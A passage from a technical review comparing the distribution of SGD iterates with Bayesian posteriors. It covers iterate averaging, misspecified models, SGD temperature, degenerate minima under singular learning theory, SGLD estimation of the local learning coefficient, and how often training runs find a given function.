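The user has more control when the gradient noise is artificial. Sui, Jia and Li (2026), in *Stochastic gradient descent based variational inference for infinite-dimensional inverse problems*, extend the constant-rate method to problems where the unknown is a whole function, such as the permeability of rock inferred from fluid pressure. The loss in these problems is not a sum over many observations, so there are no minibatches to draw. They instead add Gaussian noise of a chosen covariance to the full gradient.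 They derive the stationary covariance of the iterates in discrete time, so they do not need to assume small steps. Each step still requires solving the physical equations twice, so the method lacks the quick-to-compute gradients that make SGD attractive.

### Averages of iterates as samples

Iterate averaging is an old way to improve SGD as an optimiser: run it at a constant or slowly falling rate and report the mean of the iterates. Mandt and colleagues use the averages as posterior samples. For T consecutive iterates, with T large, the covariance of the average is about

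A⁻¹CA⁻¹ / (TS).

Neither the learning rate nor any preconditioner appears. A larger rate makes the iterates spread more widely but also makes them forget their position sooner, and the two effects cancel. If T = N/S, the average covers one pass through the data. If also C = A, its covariance is A⁻¹/N, which is the posterior covariance with the correct shape in every direction. On synthetic regression data drawn from the model, the covariance of such averages closely resembled that of the posterior. (SWAG, a method for neural networks, also uses the iterates of a run but fits a Gaussian to them.)

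Mandt and colleagues then argue that no method can draw more than one independent sample per pass. If a sampler needed fewer than N gradients for each independent sample, the mean of M samples would estimate the minimum with covariance A⁻¹/(NM), using fewer gradients than iterate averaging needs for the same accuracy. But Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky proved in 1992 that no method with access only to stochastic gradients can beat iterate averaging. The limit does not cover methods that use more knowledge of the noise, such as SAGA and control variates.

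Negrea, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample Asymptotics*, call the claim of one posterior sample per pass erroneous. Their objection concerns a correction term. In a direction of curvature λ, and with C = A, the variance of a one-pass average is

(1/Nλ) × [1 − (1 − e⁻ˣ)/x], where x = εNλ/S.

The bracket is close to one only if x is large. In the running example, x is 10 and the variance is 0.009 when ε = 0.1, but the variance is only 0.0057 when ε = 0.02. In the two-curvature example, SGD is stable only if ε is below 0.02. At ε = 0.01, the one-pass average has the correct variance in the steep direction but only 37% of the correct variance in the flatter direction. Averaging over ten passes, and multiplying the deviations by √10 to undo the extra averaging, raises this to 90%, but each sample then requires ten passes.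 Negrea and colleagues saw the same effect in a Gaussian simulation, where averages over eight passes followed the simple formula but averages over one pass did not.

Mandt and colleagues had included this correction and noted that the method requires N/S to be large relative to the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. The disagreement depends on how the learning rate changes with the amount of data. Negrea and colleagues let ε/S fall as 1/N, so x stays constant and the correction never disappears. Holding ε/S fixed makes x grow, but the iterates spread over a region that does not shrink with more data, and their mean is eventually displaced by more than the posterior width.

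Rates in between may avoid both problems. Keslin and Wu prove that the average of n iterates reaches the covariance A⁻¹CA⁻¹/n if the run discards its early steps and the rate falls faster than 1/√n but slower than 1/n, as n^(−3/4) does. Their theorem assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution and a strongly convex loss. Applied to a pass over a large dataset, it suggests that the one-sample claim can hold in the limit, but not at the rates Negrea and colleagues analysed.

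### When the model is wrong

If the model is wrong, the posterior covariance A⁻¹/N differs from the sandwich A⁻¹CA⁻¹/N, the covariance of estimates over fresh datasets. With the right tuning, constant-rate SGD can produce either:

- H = (2S/N) C⁻¹ gives the posterior covariance.
- H = (2S/N) A⁻¹ gives the sandwich covariance.

If the observations in the running example have variance 4 but the model still assumes 1, then A = 1 and C = 4. A learning rate of 0.005 gives the posterior variance, 0.01. A rate of 0.02, which matched the posterior when the model was correct, now gives 0.04, the variance of the estimate over fresh datasets. SGD picks up the extra variation because it resamples the data, while the posterior variance depends on the noise level the model assumes. The covariance of averaged iterates approaches the sandwich covariance whatever the tuning, so under a wrong model these averages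 are not posterior samples even after many passes.

Negrea and colleagues prove that, as N grows and the learning rate shrinks, the path of the iterates around a critical point converges to an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. The proof doesn't require a convex loss, Gaussian noise or a correct model. The stationary distributions also converge, as long as the preconditioned dynamics are stable at that point and no probability escapes to infinity. Adding Langevin noise to SGD preconditioned with A⁻¹ can produce any weighted sum of the two covariances. Equal weights reproduce the "bagged posterior", which averages the posteriors from many bootstrap datasets so that the result is more robust to a wrong model.

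They also predict how many passes each independent sample takes, although this part is heuristic. Sampling from the sandwich takes one pass, while sampling from the posterior takes four in the example with C = 4, because the learning rate is four times smaller. In a logistic regression on a million flight-delay observations, preconditioned SGD took 1.0 to 1.2 passes against a prediction of 1.0, and SGD without a preconditioner took about 150 against a prediction of 480. In a Poisson regression with 25 parameters, chosen to fit the delays badly, the two preconditioners gave clearly different spreads, as the theory predicts. SGD without a preconditioner diverged at comparable step sizes.

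These results assume that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow. The tuning requires an estimate of A or C, which is easy to obtain for a regression with 25 parameters.

### Reading ε/S as a temperature

A full preconditioner is impractical for neural networks, so many papers use a looser interpretation and call ε/S the temperature of training, because it sets the strength of SGD's noise. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, define a "noise scale" of approximately εN/S. They argue that this noise drives SGD towards broad minima, which hold more posterior probability than narrow ones of the same depth.

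Smith and Le tested the idea on a network with 800 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits. At a fixed learning rate, test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size was proportional to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, and to the size of the training set once that exceeded about 20,000 images. These results support the view that εN/S measures the amount of noise. They do not show that the iterates follow the distribution exp(−U/T), where U is the negative log posterior. Smith and Le note that minibatch noise is uneven and changes with the parameters.

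The formulas above show what a temperature would require. If the noise were equally strong in all directions, so that C = cI, the solution of the covariance equation would be Σ = T A⁻¹/N with

T = εNc/(2S).

That is a posterior at temperature T, and the best rate ε* gives T = 1. If C = A instead, each direction has its own temperature, εNλ/(2S). In the two-curvature example at the best rate, the temperatures are 0.02 and 1.98. Their average is 1, the temperature of the posterior, but neither direction is at that temperature. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) gives two conditions for SGD to approximate Bayesian inference: the noise must be constant and equally strong in all directions, and the loss must have no flat directions. It adds that neural networks meet neither condition.

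### Uneven noise and circulating probability

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, measured how uneven the noise is in small image classifiers and found that the rank of C was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of parameters. They write the stationary distribution as exp(−2SΦ/ε) and prove, under assumptions about the noise, that Φ equals the loss only if the noise is equally strong in all directions. Otherwise SGD concentrates around the minima of Φ, which need not be minima of the loss. When C = A and the loss is quadratic, for example, Φ is ½‖θ‖², which has the same minimum as the loss but contains no information about its curvatures.

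Uneven noise can also make probability circulate. In Langevin dynamics the flows of probability between any two places cancel, but in SGD the parameters can drift around closed loops on average even while their distribution stays constant. In their review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) therefore treat training as a system out of equilibrium that need not have a temperature in the usual sense.

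Chaudhari and Soatto present uneven noise as sufficient for such loops. But near a quadratic minimum with constant C, loops appear only if the main axes of A and C differ. In the two-curvature example the axes coincide, so there are no loops even though the noise variance is 100 times larger in one direction. With curvatures 1 and 3, and noise that has equal variance in the two directions and a correlation of ½ between them, the average flow completes a loop in about 13/ε steps. The correlation between iterates fades within about 1/ε steps, so a plot of the run would not show the loop.

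The direct evidence for loops comes from a small network trained for 100,000 passes over shrunken images of digits. Its weights showed slow periodic components and remained correlated over very long times. Slow movement along nearly flat directions could also produce this correlation, so the correlation alone is weaker evidence for loops than the measured rank of C is for uneven noise.

SGD also departs from the posterior in networks with normalisation layers. The output of these networks often does not depend on the length of the weight vector, so the data do not constrain that length and its posterior distribution depends only on the prior. Under SGD, weight decay shrinks the length and gradient noise increases it. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) derives a balance at which the fourth power of the length is proportional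 to the learning rate divided by the weight decay coefficient. The length therefore depends on the learning rate, an optimiser setting that has no effect on the posterior.

### Measuring the temperature instead of assuming it

In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) infer the temperature from training runs instead of setting it to ε/S. In physics, a system at temperature T minimises its free energy, which is its energy minus T times its entropy (a measure of how spread out it is). They take the average training loss as the energy and use the entropy of the weights. The temperature at a given learning rate is then the change in loss divided by the change in entropy when the rate changes slightly.

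They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, for 1.6 million steps at each of many constant learning rates, with the weights confined to a sphere. For a network too small to fit all the training images, the temperature rose smoothly with the learning rate. A network eight times as wide behaved similarly at moderate rates, but at low rates it never reached a stationary spread, and its temperature fell towards zero as training went on.

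A smooth temperature curve does not imply that SGD samples from exp(−U/T). At each learning rate, the free energy is lowest only among the distributions that SGD reaches at different rates, not among all distributions. Near a quadratic minimum, the same definition gives a temperature of ε Tr C/(2SD). This rises with the learning rate and, at the best rate ε*, equals 1/N, the posterior's temperature on the scale of the average loss. In the two-curvature example, the measured temperature would therefore match the posterior's even though one variance is fifty times too small. Sadrtdinov and colleagues also caution that they varied only the learning rate, used plain SGD and relied on an entropy estimate that may be biased in such high dimensions.

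The fall to zero in the wide network contradicts the ε/S reading more directly, because ε/S stayed fixed during each run. Sadrtdinov and colleagues attribute the fall to the gradient noise. If a network can fit every training example perfectly, each example's gradient is zero at the minimum, so C is zero there too and the assumption of constant noise fails. Their wide network had not fully reached this regime, since its minibatch gradients shrank more slowly than its full gradient. With smaller training sets, the two shrank at nearly the same rate.

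If all 100 observations in the running example were equal, C would be zero, and SGD at any constant rate below 2 would converge to x̄ with no spread. The posterior would still have a standard deviation of 0.1, because the observation variance is fixed at 1 in the model.

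## Minima with flat directions, where the Gaussian picture fails

A minimum is degenerate if its Hessian has at least one zero eigenvalue. The Hessian then has no inverse, so neither the Gaussian approximation to the posterior nor the quadratic analysis of SGD's spread applies. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) calls degeneracy an inherent feature of neural network loss landscapes. To compare SGD with the posterior at such minima, we need a measure of width that does not rely on curvature.

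### Volume instead of curvature

Let V(δ) be the volume of the parameter settings near a minimum whose expected loss exceeds the minimum by at most δ. As δ shrinks,

V(δ) ≈ c δ^λ (log 1/δ)^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ, which no longer stands for an eigenvalue, is the local learning coefficient. The whole number m is its multiplicity. At a non-degenerate minimum with d parameters, λ = d/2 and m = 1. At a degenerate one λ is smaller, because more of the nearby settings are almost as good as the best.

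| Expected loss, up to a constant | Parameters | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| w²/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| (a + b)²/2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (ab)²/2, at the origin | 2 | 1/2 | 2 |

In the third row, the loss depends only on the sum a + b, so the two parameters count as one. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) therefore interpret 2λ as an effective number of parameters in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*.

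### Where the posterior concentrates as data grow

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, extends the large-sample theory of Bayesian inference to degenerate models. Its main result concerns the posterior probability of a region around a minimum θ̂. Before normalisation, the negative logarithm of that probability is

N L(θ̂) + λ log N + terms of order log log N,

with the prior left out of L. The first term measures fit. The second is a penalty for complexity, and it replaces the (d/2) log N of regular models.

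If two basins fit equally well, the posterior probability of the one with the smaller λ, relative to the other, grows in proportion to N raised to the difference in λ. So among settings that fit exactly equally well, the posterior concentrates on the most degenerate ones, those with the smallest λ, as N grows. If the basins fit differently, the one with more posterior probability can change with the amount of data. Suppose one basin has an average loss 0.001 lower and the other has a λ smaller by 10. Ignoring constants, the second basin has more posterior probability as long as 0.001 N is less than 10 log N, which holds up to about 117,000 observations, and the first has more beyond that.

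All of this theory concerns Bayesian learning. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, points out that it does not apply directly to SGD, and *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) says there is little reason in advance to expect a local search such as SGD to prefer the most degenerate solutions. N also does not correspond to training time, as Cullen and colleagues stress in their study of grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. They use λ to rank the competing basins, and treat when SGD moves between them as a separate question about the optimiser.

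### A one-parameter example: w²x

For example, a model with one parameter w might predict an outcome y as w²x, where x is the input. If x and y are independent standard normal variables and the loss is half the squared error, the expected loss is w⁴/2 plus a constant. It is minimised at w = 0, where its second derivative is zero and λ is 1/4.

The idealised posterior exp(−N w⁴/2) has a width of order N^(−1/4). Its standard deviation is about 0.22 for 100 observations and 0.07 for 10,000, so a hundred times more data narrows it by a factor of about three, compared with ten at a non-degenerate minimum.

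Suppose SGD draws S fresh observations at each step. The gradient for one observation is −2wx(y − w²x), which has mean 2w³. Near zero, the variance of the minibatch gradient is 4w²/S, so the noise disappears at w = 0. Small changes in w do not affect the prediction to first order there, so every observation gives a zero gradient and w stays at zero.

Close to zero the cubic pull is negligible, and a step multiplies w by 1 + 2εq, where q is the minibatch mean of xy. This mean has expected value zero and variance 1/S. For small ε, the expected change in log|w| per step is therefore about

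−2ε²/S.

Since this is negative, log|w| drifts towards minus infinity and w collapses to zero, even though the learning rate never falls. The noise itself causes the collapse, because a random sequence of equally large percentage gains and losses shrinks a quantity over time. With ε = 0.01 and S = 1, the typical size of w falls by a factor of e about every 5,000 steps. Further out, where |w| exceeds √(ε/S), the pull of the loss does most of the shrinking. (A run that starts far out can also overshoot and diverge.)

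The variance calculations used for quadratic losses would miss this collapse. Near zero, the average of w² across runs grows by a factor of 1 + 4ε²/S per step, because w becomes large in a few runs while shrinking towards zero in nearly all the others. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) defines stability as convergence in probability, which covers such cases.

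On the same loss, by contrast, Langevin dynamics injects noise that is as strong at w = 0 as elsewhere, so its iterates stay as spread out as the posterior.

### The same model on a fixed dataset

With N fixed observations, the average loss is a constant plus

−b w² + ½ s w⁴,

where b is the mean of xy over the dataset and s is the mean of x². Fresh draws correspond to b = 0, but in a dataset of 100 observations b typically differs from zero by about 0.1.

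If b is negative, as in about half of all datasets, w = 0 is an ordinary minimum with positive curvature. Every observation's gradient vanishes there, so SGD at a small constant rate still converges to it. If b is positive, zero becomes a local maximum, with minima at ±√(b/s). For b = 0.1 and s = 1, the minima are at about ±0.32, and the posterior barely separates them, since its density at zero is 61% of its density at the peaks.

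SGD at this local maximum has two opposing tendencies. The slope of the loss increases log|w| by 2εb per step and the noise decreases it by about 2ε²/S, so w collapses to zero if

ε/S > b.

In the example with one observation per step, this happens at learning rates above roughly 0.1. At a rate of 0.01, w instead fluctuates around one of the two minima with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The posterior covers both minima and the region between them, so neither run resembles it. (The two minima give the same predictions, because only w² enters the model, but the posterior also includes the smaller values of w² in between.)

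Earlier papers had found this kind of collapse. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) proves that it occurs in a family of one-dimensional problems when the factor by which each step multiplies the distance has a negative expected logarithm. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) simulates a loss of the same quartic form with noise proportional to the parameter, and derives a threshold that depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size.

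Lowering the learning rate makes zero repel w again, because the noise term shrinks faster than the slope term. But a run that has already collapsed towards zero moves away slowly. From w = 10⁻⁹ in the example, the learning rates over the remaining steps would have to add up to about 100 before w returned to the scale of the minima. An annealed run can therefore end near a local maximum because the learning rate was high much earlier in training.

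### Experiments on landscapes with known degeneracy

In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Corlouer (2024) extended this comparison to several losses. Each model predicts Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial, and x and y are again standard normal noise, so the expected loss is a constant plus a multiple of Q². The λ values in the table come from the volume law and are half those given by the formula in the post.

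| Loss | λ | Where SGD runs went |
|---|---|---|
| (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴ | 1/2 at −w₀, 1/4 at w₀ | To w₀, if the learning rate was high enough |
| (w + w₀)⁴(w − w₀)⁶ | 1/4 at −w₀, 1/6 at w₀ | To the minimum of the basin they started in |
| (w₁² + w₂²)² w₁² | 1/2 on the line w₁ = 0, 1/3 at the origin | Along the line towards the origin |
| (w₁² + w₂²)² w₁⁴ | 1/4 on the line and at the origin (m = 2 at the origin) | To the line, where they stuck |

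In the first experiment, Corlouer started 10,000 runs at random points between the two minima, with w₀ = 1.8, a learning rate of 0.01 and minibatches of 20. Within 500 steps almost all of them had left the non-degenerate minimum for the degenerate one, whose basin has more posterior volume. They probably left because the non-degenerate minimum was too sharp for the step size, not because of the difference in volume. The curvature there is about 168 when the loss carries the usual factor of ½, so εA is about 1.7, close to the value of 2 at which SGD becomes unstable on a quadratic. This would explain why a sharper minimum made escape easier even though the barrier was higher, and why the batch size had little effect.

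The results for the second loss support this explanation. Both minima are flat, so neither is unstable, and no run moved from the less degenerate minimum to the more degenerate one. As N grows, the posterior concentrates entirely on the more degenerate minimum, but the share of SGD runs that ended there equalled the share that started in its basin.

The two-dimensional losses have no barrier. Both are zero everywhere on the line w₁ = 0, so gradient descent could stop anywhere on it. For each loss, Corlouer ran 1,000 trajectories of 5,000 steps from random starting points and compared their end points with the posterior.

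With the factor w₁², the loss near the line is about w₂⁴w₁². It rises steeply on both sides of the line, and minibatch noise keeps pushing w₁ off it. Away from the line, each gradient step also moves w₂ towards zero. The runs therefore zigzag along the line towards the origin, the most degenerate point, more and more slowly. After 5,000 steps they had not reached it, and their distribution differed from the posterior. Corlouer conjectures that both distributions would concentrate at the origin in the limit of infinite time.

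SGD and the posterior both favour the origin, but for different reasons, so SGD and Langevin dynamics approach it at different rates. Under SGD, the gradient noise and the curvature in the w₁ direction both grow as w₂⁴ near the line, so w₁ has a variance of about ε/(2S) at every point along it. The average pull on w₂ is then (ε/S)w₂³ (again with the factor of ½), which weakens near the origin. Under Langevin dynamics, the variance of w₁ is 1/(N w₂⁴) and the pull on w₂ is proportional to 1/w₂, which strengthens near the origin.

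With w₁⁴ in place of w₁², the gradient of Q is zero on the line, as it is at w = 0 in the w²x model. Near the line the noise fades along with the loss, and nothing moves w₂. In runs with a learning rate of 0.01 and minibatches of 20, the distance to the origin stayed constant once a trajectory reached the line. The end points remained spread along the line, while the posterior concentrated increasingly around the origin.

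The experiment clearly shows that SGD gets stuck, but this last contrast with the posterior is weaker than it looks, because at realistic sample sizes the posterior would also be spread along much of the line. By the volume law, λ is 1/4 both on the line and at the origin. The origin differs only in having a higher multiplicity, so the posterior concentrates there logarithmically. On the stretch of the line within 1 of the origin, it would take about 10¹⁶ observations to put a little over half of the posterior probability within 0.1 of the origin.

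Corlouer explains the sticking by showing that, for these models, the covariance of the gradient noise is proportional to the Hessian near a minimum with Q = 0, so a direction without curvature has no noise. The proof covers models that are linear in the input, and Corlouer notes that the exact conditions for nonlinear networks are unknown.

Corlouer, Semler and two co-authors extended the analysis to larger models in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*. These networks multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row, so they compute only linear functions, but their losses have many degenerate minima. Corlouer and colleagues tracked how strongly the network has learned each component of its target. If the outcomes contain no noise, the stationary distribution of this strength is a single point, the same one that noiseless training reaches.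 With noise in the outcomes, it is approximately Gaussian with a variance proportional to ε/S, although they suspect that this distribution also shrinks to a point in the long run. The calculation assumes that the layers stay balanced and aligned with the target during training.

### A proposed tempered posterior for SGD

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, argue that SGD does approximate the posterior near degenerate minima, at a different temperature. They treat late training as diffusion through a porous material. A freely diffusing particle moves a distance proportional to √t in time t, while a particle in a porous material keeps running into dead ends and moves more slowly. They describe the distance of the weights from their starting point by

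R(t) ∝ t^(d_s/2λ),

where d_s, the spectral dimension, measures how quickly SGD spreads into the low-loss region. The exponent is below ½ when diffusion is slowed.

To turn this into a distribution, they average over details smaller than a length ξ and replace the gradient noise with a single diffusion coefficient,

D_ξ = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s).

In a region where D_ξ is roughly constant, the steady state of their equation is proportional to exp(−L/D_ξ), with a friction constant set to one. With a flat prior, this is the posterior at temperature T = N D_ξ. The temperature can differ between regions with different λ, and the authors interpret this difference as a correction for how easily SGD reaches each region.

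They measured the movement of weights in small language models, image classifiers and networks trained on handwritten digits. For three language models, the fitted exponents were between 0.32 and 0.49, and power laws explained about 98% of the variance. This is good evidence that the weights move more slowly than free diffusion would predict. It is little evidence about the role of λ, because they calculate d_s by multiplying the fitted exponent by 2λ, so any other value of λ would fit equally well. Their bound d_s ≤ λ doesn't test λ either, since it only requires the exponent to be at most ½.

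The derivation of the steady state has a more serious gap. It starts from noise proportional to the Hessian, then justifies using a single coefficient by showing that the difference between it and the full noise matrix vanishes as ε/S goes to zero. But the coefficient and the matrix both vanish in that limit, and the ratio between the noise in different directions does not change. This is why SGD's spread in the earlier two-curvature example did not match the posterior at any temperature.

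They tested this directly by training 500 networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, to separate two interlocking half-moons of points. Each network started from a different random initialisation and made 200 passes through 512 training points. They discarded the runs that had not converged, grouped the remaining solutions into clusters, and compared the share in each cluster with the share of SGLD samples there. SGD put more weight on one cluster than SGLD did. After tempering with ξ = 0.5, the shares nearly matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009.

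Several features of the test make this agreement weaker evidence than the small divergence suggests:

- The theory does not determine ξ. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose it by comparing the theoretical distribution with the observed one at different values. If ξ is below 1 and diffusion is slowed, the formula gives a D_ξ above 1 and hence a temperature above N, but they present it as a scaling law and not an exact relation.
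- The reference is not independent of SGD. They started SGLD from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest estimated λ, so it sampled around places that SGD had already found.
- The 500 end points are results of independent runs, while the theory describes the stationary distribution of a long run. Matching shares of clusters also leaves the spread within each cluster untested.

The authors also assume that a steady state exists, and the abstract of the conference version adds the qualifier "if it exists". They prove that no stationary distribution exists if the displacement has even a small component that grows in proportion to time. Slower growth is also a problem, because weights still moving away from their starting point as a power of time have not reached a steady state.

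### Sampling around one minimum

Testing such theories requires estimates of λ, and researchers usually obtain these by sampling. The standard estimator draws settings near a trained solution θ̂ from the posterior at temperature T = log N, and computes

λ̂ = (N/T) × (average loss of the samples − loss at θ̂).

This follows from the volume law. If the volume grows as δ^λ, the samples' excess loss has a density proportional to δ^(λ−1) exp(−Nδ/T), with mean λT/N. For a quadratic minimum λ = d/2, so at T = 1 the average excess in N L is d/2, as found earlier. To keep the sampler near θ̂, the estimator adds a Gaussian prior centred there.

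The accuracy of λ̂ depends on whether the sampler works at degenerate minima, and existing theory does not guarantee that it does. The convergence proofs for SGLD assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the centre. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate the usual conditions, because their loss is a polynomial of degree four or higher. The w²x model also violates them, because its loss is w⁴.

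Lacking a proof, Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark from deep linear networks, for which mathematicians recently worked out exact values of λ. It covers the most degenerate solutions in networks of about 100,000 to 100 million parameters, and more typical solutions in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. They tested five samplers: SGLD, two variants of it that rescale each parameter's steps as the optimisers RMSProp and Adam do, stochastic gradient HMC, and a related method with a thermostat.

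Every sampler had step sizes at which its average error was close to zero. The two rescaled variants were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, gave less variable estimates and ranked solutions correctly more often. Plain SGLD diverged in a significant fraction of runs at the step sizes where its average error was close to zero.

The errors also depended on how degenerate the solution was. SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones. The rescaled variants overestimated λ at typical solutions. These biases may therefore not cancel when two solutions are compared, and plain SGLD exaggerates the difference between a very degenerate solution and a typical one.

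Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), in *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, trained networks on images of digits and clothing with SGD and with natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse Fisher information. SGD reached solutions with lower estimated λ at a range of network sizes, and switching from SGD to natural gradient descent late in training often raised the estimate. The posterior is the same for both optimisers, so the solutions from at least one of them must be distributed differently from the posterior. Saghir and colleagues estimated λ with SGLD, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the trace of the Hessian, which requires no sampling, was also lower for SGD. Hennick and De Baerdemacker also estimated λ with SGLD, using a single chain of 400 draws and keeping the early ones.

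Hitchcock and Hoogland also estimated λ for individual attention heads in a four-layer language model, where no exact values exist. The RMSProp variant gave consistent estimates throughout training. It returned invalid numbers when its step size was too large, whereas SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates without obvious warning. Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend the RMSProp variant partly for this reason, although deep linear networks may not contain every kind of degeneracy found in nonlinear networks.

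Local sampling remains a standard tool. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), for example, draws posterior samples using a stochastic-gradient sampler held near a trained parameter by a Gaussian prior. Such samples describe the posterior around the solution that training happened to reach, but not how probable that basin is relative to the others.

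## How often training finds a given function, compared with its posterior probability

A network has too many basins for anyone to list their posterior probabilities, but functions are easier to compare. Many weight settings compute the same function, and only the predictions matter. So we can measure how often independent training runs produce a given function f, and compare that frequency with the posterior probability of f.

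The posterior probability of a function is the total posterior probability of all the weight settings that compute it. It is simplest for a classifier whose labels contain no noise. The likelihood is then 1 for functions that label every training example correctly and 0 for all others, and Bayes' rule becomes

P(f | D) = P(f) / P(D) for every function f that fits the data D.

Here P(f) is the probability that weights drawn at random from the prior compute f, and P(D) is the total probability of the functions that fit the data. Among those functions, one has a higher posterior probability than another only because it takes up more of the weight space, as measured by the prior.

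### A million training runs

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) estimated how often training finds a given function and compared this with the function's posterior probability. They counted two functions as the same if they gave the same labels to a small test set. With 100 test images and two classes, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions, or about 10³⁰.

In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Each run started from random weights and stopped after the first pass in which the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They did a million runs, recorded the labels the network gave to the 100 test images in each run, and counted how often each set of 100 labels occurred.

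They estimated the posterior with the neural network Gaussian process, which is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Drawing random weights was impractical because almost no draw would fit 10,000 images. They treated the two classes as target values of +1 and −1, computed the posterior of the network's output at each test image, drew a million samples and kept only the signs. This works for the squared-error loss. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, they needed a further approximation that made the posterior probabilities less accurate.

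The two sets of probabilities agreed closely. A sampled function's probabilities under SGD and under the posterior were typically within a factor of ten of each other, although the average function that fits the training data has a posterior probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both cases. The two methods found 913 functions in common, which held 97.7% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

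The match is less surprising than the number of functions suggests, because errors on different test images were nearly independent. Multiplying the error rates of single images gave a good estimate of how often several errors occur together. The probabilities of all 10³⁰ functions therefore follow roughly from 100 error rates, so SGD and the posterior roughly agree on them if they give each image a similar error rate.

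The correlation also appeared for convolutional networks on images of clothing, for a recurrent network on film reviews and for a small set of radar measurements. It tightened as the number of training digits grew from 1,000 to 20,000. The neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent in very wide networks, matched SGD less well than the posterior did. The functions it found accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's probability.

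### Why runs might follow the posterior

Mingard and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Matthews and co-authors that gradient descent on linear regression produces exact posterior samples when the starting weights are Gaussian. The earlier model that estimates a mean as a + b illustrates this when the data contain no noise. Every run ends at the observed value of a + b. Gradient descent does not change a − b, so if a and b start as draws from their priors, a − b ends with its posterior distribution. The randomness comes entirely from the starting point, not from the minibatches. When the outcomes are noisy, the runs no longer match the posterior, because they all still end at the best-fitting value of a + b while the posterior spreads around it.

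For nonlinear networks, there is only a heuristic argument. If we ignore minibatch noise, the probability that SGD finds a function is the share of starting points that lead to it. If the volumes of functions differ by many orders of magnitude, many more starting points probably lead to a function with a large volume than to one with a small volume. This argument does not require SGD to reach a stationary distribution, so it can apply to runs that stop as soon as they fit the training data.

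The argument also predicts that the match should weaken when the posterior is less concentrated on a few functions. This happened in an experiment that replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. The functions that both methods found then held 99.3% of the posterior probability, but the optimiser found them in only 24.3% of its runs. The optimiser's test error was 13.4%, against 5.8% for the posterior.

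### What "almost" concedes

The full title of the paper answers its own question with "Well, almost". Mingard and colleagues mean that the posterior determines the probabilities to first order, on a logarithmic scale, and that the optimiser and its settings cause smaller deviations. For example, they trained the digit network with the optimiser Adam and cross-entropy loss at several batch sizes:

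| Batch size | Learning rate | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | standard | 1.13% |
| 128 | standard | 2.20% |
| 512 | standard | 2.67% |
| 512 | four times higher | 2.14% |

The posterior does not depend on batch size, so it cannot match all of these runs. The second and last rows have similar average errors, and their most frequent functions also had nearly the same probabilities. With squared-error loss, the trend reversed and larger batches gave lower error. Function probabilities also depended on the optimiser. Adam and Adagrad gave similar probabilities, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other.

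These deviations matter little for Mingard and colleagues' main question, which is why networks with more parameters than data generalise when nearly all the functions that fit the training data generalise poorly. A factor of ten is negligible next to a bias of thirty orders of magnitude, so their evidence on that question is strong for the tasks they tested. The deviations matter more for uncertainty, where a factor of ten is the difference between a 5% and a 50% chance that a label is wrong. The comparison also ignores each network's predicted probabilities and covers only the labels of at most 100 test inputs at a time. Doubling the test set would require roughly squaring the number of runs.

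### The volume hypothesis

The related volume hypothesis is that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. If that is true, almost any method that fits the data without favouring bad solutions will generalise, and SGD needs no special bias. "Volume" here means prior probability, so the hypothesis is about the posterior. It is weaker than the claim that SGD matches the posterior, because SGD could find individual good functions in proportions quite different from their posterior probabilities.

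Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, after training networks without gradients. Their simplest method, guess and check, repeatedly draws random weights until the network fits the training data. With few training examples, the gradient-free methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that the result holds with a different loss function but not with an architecture designed to have no bias towards simple functions. Good generalisation therefore depends on how the architecture maps weights to functions.

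### Random guessing against SGD

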